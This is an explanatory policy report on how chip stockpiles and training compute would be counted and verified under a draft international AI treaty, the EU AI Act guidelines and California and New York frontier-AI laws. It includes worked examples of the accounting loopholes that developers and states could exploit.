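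The draft treaty would put 105,000 chips on the country's own register, assuming the boxed and failed chips were in groups large enough to be clusters. The 20,000 chips abroad would go on the registers of their host countries. If the country had imported all its domestic chips under the diffusion rule's licences, BIS would also have counted 105,000, about twice the basic allocation. If the owners were Chinese, the rule of November 2026 would not cover the chips at home but would require licences for supplying data centres abroad. The 20,000 chips there are more than 26 times the 758 that the rule allows at a single centre or linked group.

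Exempting chips that serve customers would change the total more than any other choice. If half of the 80,000 chips only served customers, the total under the first rule would be 40,000, less than a third of what the companies own.

The choice also affects what the owners do. Under the first rule, they could buy any number of spares, keep them in boxes, and then install them all at once. Under the last, they would have a good reason to get dead chips destroyed quickly. They would also have a good reason to rent chips from foreign companies instead of buying them, because a count by ownership leaves out rented chips.

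### The first inventory

Inspectors need a starting total before they can check changes to it. The draft treaty gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate their clusters and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, with serial numbers where they exist. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days, and the technical body would have to approve any transfer, with 14 days' notice. Governments could require owners to report, search sales records and interview technicians who build data centres. Scher and colleagues also consider starting with the largest sites, with those above 100,000 H100-equivalents due in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. They warn that doing this in stages would give a dishonest state more time to hide chips.

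Comparing the registers with what the factories made is the nearest equivalent of the IAEA's check of enriched product against feed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes that firms document each transfer along the supply chain, and that inspectors visit chip factories, audit their inventories and check that they have the manufacturing capacity they claim. This works better for new chips than for chips already sold, because the maker's records may show only the first buyer. ChinaTalk reports that the US government has confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, that would buy about 240,000 H100s.

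Inspectors could check random samples instead of every chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest using such samples to check chips' locations and owners from manufacture to destruction. If 1% of the chips on a list are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, whether the list has 50,000 chips or five million. If only 0.1% are missing, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

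The list inspectors sample from determines what they can find. If they sample a country's register, they can discover that registered chips are missing, such as spares removed from their boxes, but they will never find a chip the country did not register. To find unregistered chips, they would have to sample the factories' output. Sampling also cannot settle who was at fault, since a chip may be missing because of theft, a clerical error or a secret data centre. Scher and colleagues concede that a state might deliberately undermine its own search for chips, and they rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to catch this.

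### Checking that an exempt chip stays out of use

Different exemptions need different checks. The draft treaty calls for failed chips to be destroyed under supervision, which leaves nothing to monitor. Inspectors could treat boxed chips like cylinders of UF6, counting them once, sealing the crates and returning to check the seals. This would be far cheaper than monitoring what a working chip does.

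A chip that is installed but switched off is harder to check, though turning it on can be detected. Baker and colleagues propose sensors outside the chips that record measurements such as power draw. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 15,000 of them at full load would draw about 10 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide at a site with a meter. These sensors would help less with chips that are allowed to run models but not train them, because both uses draw power. For those chips, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the traffic between chips with what the declared work should produce. They also describe tamper-proof server enclosures that could block prohibited work.

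More precise controls do not exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips with built-in mechanisms that could reliably report or restrict their use even if a state tried to cheat covertly. Until then, they would rely on inspectors with physical access to the chips, so they want the chips gathered in few enough places for inspectors to cover.

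Companies could instead log the hours that each type of chip spends on each kind of work, and auditors could check these records and add up the types with a conversion like the H100-equivalent. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not hold up against companies trying to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents, that would be 6,000, or 40% of the 15,000 that a 15% cap would allow for research.

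## Which training runs and models would count

A cap on chips limits how fast a country or company can compute. Several laws and one draft treaty instead set thresholds for the total computation a developer uses to train an AI model. This total is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The thresholds are powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

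Chips resemble the centrifuges in the Iranian deal, and FLOP resemble separative work. A developer with 100,000 H100s running at half their peak speed would spend 10^26 FLOP in 23 days. With 10,000 chips it would need about eight months. A cap on chips therefore delays a large training run without preventing it, while a threshold on computation applies however long the run takes.

Iran could get back under its cap by diluting its enriched uranium, but a developer cannot undo computation it has already used, so a model's total can only rise. The thresholds also apply to each model separately, whereas the cap applied to Iran's stockpile as a whole. A company could train ten models at 9 × 10^25 FLOP each and have none above 10^26, so whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on where its training is considered to begin and end.

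### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, if the models match or exceed the most advanced ones. It presumes that a general-purpose model meets this condition if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The developer can contest the presumption, but must supply the evidence and cannot rely on safeguards added to the model.

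The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training computation. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers should generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. That includes pretraining, the long initial run in which a model learns from a large body of text, and all later training by the same developer, even after release. A developer that releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and keeps improving it may therefore have to notify the Commission months later.

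Synthetic data is material that an AI model generates for use in training. The computation used to generate it counts unless the data are public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100. The exemption exists because a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic data from anything else on the internet. Read literally, the exemption would also let a developer lower its total by publishing its own synthetic data, although competitors could then use the data too.

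Computation does not count if it improves a model only through what people learn from it. This excludes exploratory experiments and failed training runs that the developer abandons. If the developer restarts from a failed run's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), it has to count the computation that produced them. Safety tests and the training of helper models, such as those that score a model's answers, also do not count.

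Combining models can push the total over the threshold with almost no new work. If a developer averages the weights of two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original's training computation. The test is relative because the same additional data takes more computation on a larger model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that such a company has to document only its own changes. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the test becomes a third of the threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the most advanced class. If the original took 10^26 FLOP, this limit is a tenth of the one that would apply if the company knew the figure. The guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications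 add up. If three companies in turn each added 30% to the running total, they would more than double the computation behind the model, and none of them would take on the duties.

Developers can estimate the total from their hardware or from the model itself:

C = N × L × H × U, or C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the hardware formula, N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed actually used. In the other formula, which works for many language models, P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of six reflects two operations per parameter to process each token and four to adjust the weights. Training a model for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s running at half their peak speed takes about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

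The estimate may be off by 30%, so a reported 8 × 10^25 could be anything from 5.6 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26. That is accurate enough to decide who has to notify a regulator, but a ban would need a smaller margin of error. When Iran breached its cap in July 2019, it was over by only about 1%.

The official publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists only the version of 18 July 2025. The Commission's power to fine developers under these rules began on 2 August 2026.

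### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA archive of AI laws, *California SB 53*, 2025). The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good answers) and "other material modifications". The definition does not mention synthetic data or failed runs.

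New York's RAISE Act began with a broader definition. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the December 2025 version, which also covered models made by knowledge distillation. Distillation uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A distilled model counted if the computation for distillation cost more than $5 million.

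Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of New York's frontier AI law on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version dropped distillation and the requirement that an ordinary frontier model cost more than $100 million in computation. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses almost the same definition as California. It exempts academic research at accredited New York universities and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In both states the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

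Neither state has a test like the EU's one-third rule, which leaves a gap when two companies share the training. Suppose company A pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and company B adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The result is a frontier model, because the total of 1.1 × 10^26 includes the original run. But the laws define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to meet the threshold, and on a literal reading neither company qualifies. A regulator could argue that B inherits A's computation, but then anyone who briefly fine-tuned a published model above 10^26 FLOP on one chip would also be a frontier developer. Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the laws cover them.

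### The draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has much lower thresholds because its purpose is to stop development. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any run above 10^23 FLOP on an already pretrained model. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could exempt safe activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

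The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters. This includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings. Generating synthetic data changes no parameters, so it appears to fall outside the definition. The EU gives every operation equal weight, but the draft converts operations to their 16-bit equivalent if that produces a higher total. If the conversion is proportional to bit length, 6 × 10^23 operations on 32-bit numbers would count as 1.2 × 10^24 and break the ban.

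The limits apply to each run, and the definitions do not combine successive runs on the same model. A developer could split a job into a hundred runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, none of which would need approval, and spend 9 × 10^23 in total. The draft's limit on unregistered clusters would make this slow. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need nearly a week for each run and about 21 months for all of them. A larger site could do the work faster, but inspectors would be present and could notice the repeated runs.

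### A worked example

Suppose that a developer spends 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP on one model. The table shows how each set of rules would count it.

| Computation | FLOP | EU guidelines | California and New York | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | 40 times the limit for one run |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | 300 times the limit for later training, if one run |
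| Synthetic data | 2 × 10^25 | Counts unless public | Not mentioned | Apparently not a training run |
| Failed runs | 2 × 10^25 | Does not count if abandoned | Not mentioned | Each is a run of its own |
| Total | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 on the narrowest reading | No total |

The model passes 10^26 only if all four items count. In California and New York, the developer could defend a total of 7 × 10^25 based on the wording, though a cautious developer would add the synthetic data. In Europe the choice makes no difference, because each item alone is above 10^25. The accounting rules matter most to developers whose totals are close to a threshold, as Iran's was in 2019.

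Reinforcement learning and training on synthetic data can be very similar. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. A developer could instead generate the same answers, keep the best and fine-tune the model on them. If a rule counts reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, switching methods removes most of that computation from the total. Developers would then have a reason to switch, much as Iran had a reason to classify uranium as waste instead of scrap.

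### Distilled models

Distillation can make a model more capable than the computation in its own training suggests. Suppose a developer trains a parent model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP by the European Commission's formula. Another company then has the parent write a trillion tokens and trains a model of 20 billion parameters on them. Writing the text takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP and training the small model about 1.2 × 10^23. Under the EU guidelines, both count toward the small model's total, but the parent's training does not. That total is about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 2% of the parent's and well under the EU threshold.

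New York's original $5 million test would probably have missed this model too. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at half speed, 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $2.4 million.

A rule could add the parent's computation in full, but it would then treat a small model that had learned from a few thousand of the parent's answers the same as the parent. The company doing the distillation may not know how much computation the parent took, and if the answers came from public web pages, it may not even know that its model has a parent. Testing the finished model's abilities would avoid these problems, but a developer could not do this before training.

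Under the EU guidelines, everything a developer does to a model after its large pretraining run counts as part of the same model. The guidelines mention distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart, so a developer's own small version seems to share the status of the large one. But a rival's version with the same abilities would be judged on its own training compute.

### Whether models can be a stock

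Finished models are the nearest counterpart to Iran's enriched uranium, since their weights are the product of training. A cap on models would be very hard to check. The IAEA could compare the uranium leaving a plant with the uranium going in, but copying a model uses up nothing that inspectors could measure. A trillion parameters at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The number of copies would also be a poor guide to danger, because an extra copy does little without chips to run it.

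Counting distinct models raises the separate problem of how to treat variants. Suppose a company pretrains one model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and makes three versions, using another 3 × 10^25 for each. Under the state laws, each version counts as 7 × 10^25. The three counts add up to 2.1 × 10^26, although the company used only 1.3 × 10^26, so regulators cannot add up models' compute the way the IAEA added up kilograms. If the weights are public, outsiders may make many more variants.

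A model with published weights does not fit a national count. Anyone can keep a copy, so the model would belong in every country's total or in none. The EU excuses developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if the model falls in the most advanced class. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models but limit further training on them to 10^23 FLOP a run. That limit would be hard to enforce for a published model, because many people hold the weights and small clusters would not be registered.

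Unreleased models count in California but may not in Europe. SB 53 applies once a developer starts training a frontier model, and large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The EU's duties apply to models on the market, and the Act excludes models in research and development before they reach the market. The guidelines narrow this exclusion by treating a model used only internally as on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that only helped its developer's researchers could still be excluded.

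SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. Guarding weights is more practical than counting them. If a regulator needed a count, large pretraining runs would be the best unit, because they are few and need many chips in one place for weeks. The count would still miss distilled models and understate how much computation developers use if they do most of their training after pretraining.

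### Computation and capability

Computation is useful to regulators because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate in advance. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and lets a model below its thresholds count if it is capable enough.

The proxy gets worse as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would take 10^25 about two years later and 10^24 two years after that. Progress can come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind current language models, with a 7.2-fold saving.

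In the worked example, the total ranges from 7 × 10^25 on the narrowest reading to 1.1 × 10^26 if everything counts. A threefold annual improvement makes up that difference in about five months. The choice of what to count determines which developers have duties this year, but it has little effect on how capable a model can be without reaching the threshold.

Some capable models were already below the thresholds in 2025. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and describe models of this scale as near the frontier. Both are under the EU's 10^25 and at most a twentieth of the American states' 10^26. The European Commission can designate such a model individually, but the state laws include no such power.

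Developers also let models reason for longer when answering questions, which uses more computation. Training thresholds don't count this computation unless the answers later become training data. Scher and colleagues cite OpenAI's o-series models as an early sign that development may come to depend less on large training runs. They expect their limits to work if governments adopt them soon. If someone had already trained a model that was dangerous to run, they think governments would also have to control its use, by more invasive means.

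### A fixed number or a standing body

A fixed threshold lets a developer find out before training whether a rule applies. SB 53 lists this as a consideration for anyone proposing a new definition, along with simplicity and whether outsiders can check the answer. Scher and colleagues also argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of words. They cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Iranian cap is a partial counterexample, because the parties still had to negotiate over what it covered even though the number never changed.

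Improved training methods are the reason to revise the threshold, but governments disagree about whether to raise or lower it. It should fall if the aim is to catch dangerous models, since less computation is needed for the same ability, and rise if the aim is to regulate only the leading developers, since they are spending more. California has chosen the latter. From 2027 its Department of Technology will recommend each year how to keep the definition focused on models at the frontier, and the legislature will decide. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. New York's new regulator can write rules to implement that state's law and will recommend changes to the legislature from 2028.

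The European Commission can act faster. It can adjust the 10^25 threshold through secondary legislation and rewrite its guidelines without legislation. In 2025 it proposed 10^22 FLOP as the threshold for a general-purpose model, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Orrick. The final guidelines raised it to 10^23 because several of the smaller models used to set the first figure had come from academic and non-profit research.

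Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which argues against building superintelligence, proposes an international agency that could lower a limit on computation to compensate for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Either country could therefore block a lower threshold, and better algorithms would in effect loosen the limit about threefold with each year of deadlock.

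Negotiators could reverse that default. The old UN sanctions on Iran were to return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and a threshold could likewise fall by two-thirds each year unless the members agreed to hold it. Inspectors would soon struggle to enforce the falling threshold. If it started at 10^24 FLOP, it would reach 10^22 in a little over four years, and sixteen H100s can do 10^22 in about a week. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, though they acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. If the methods stopped improving, the threshold could stay at a level that inspectors can enforce.
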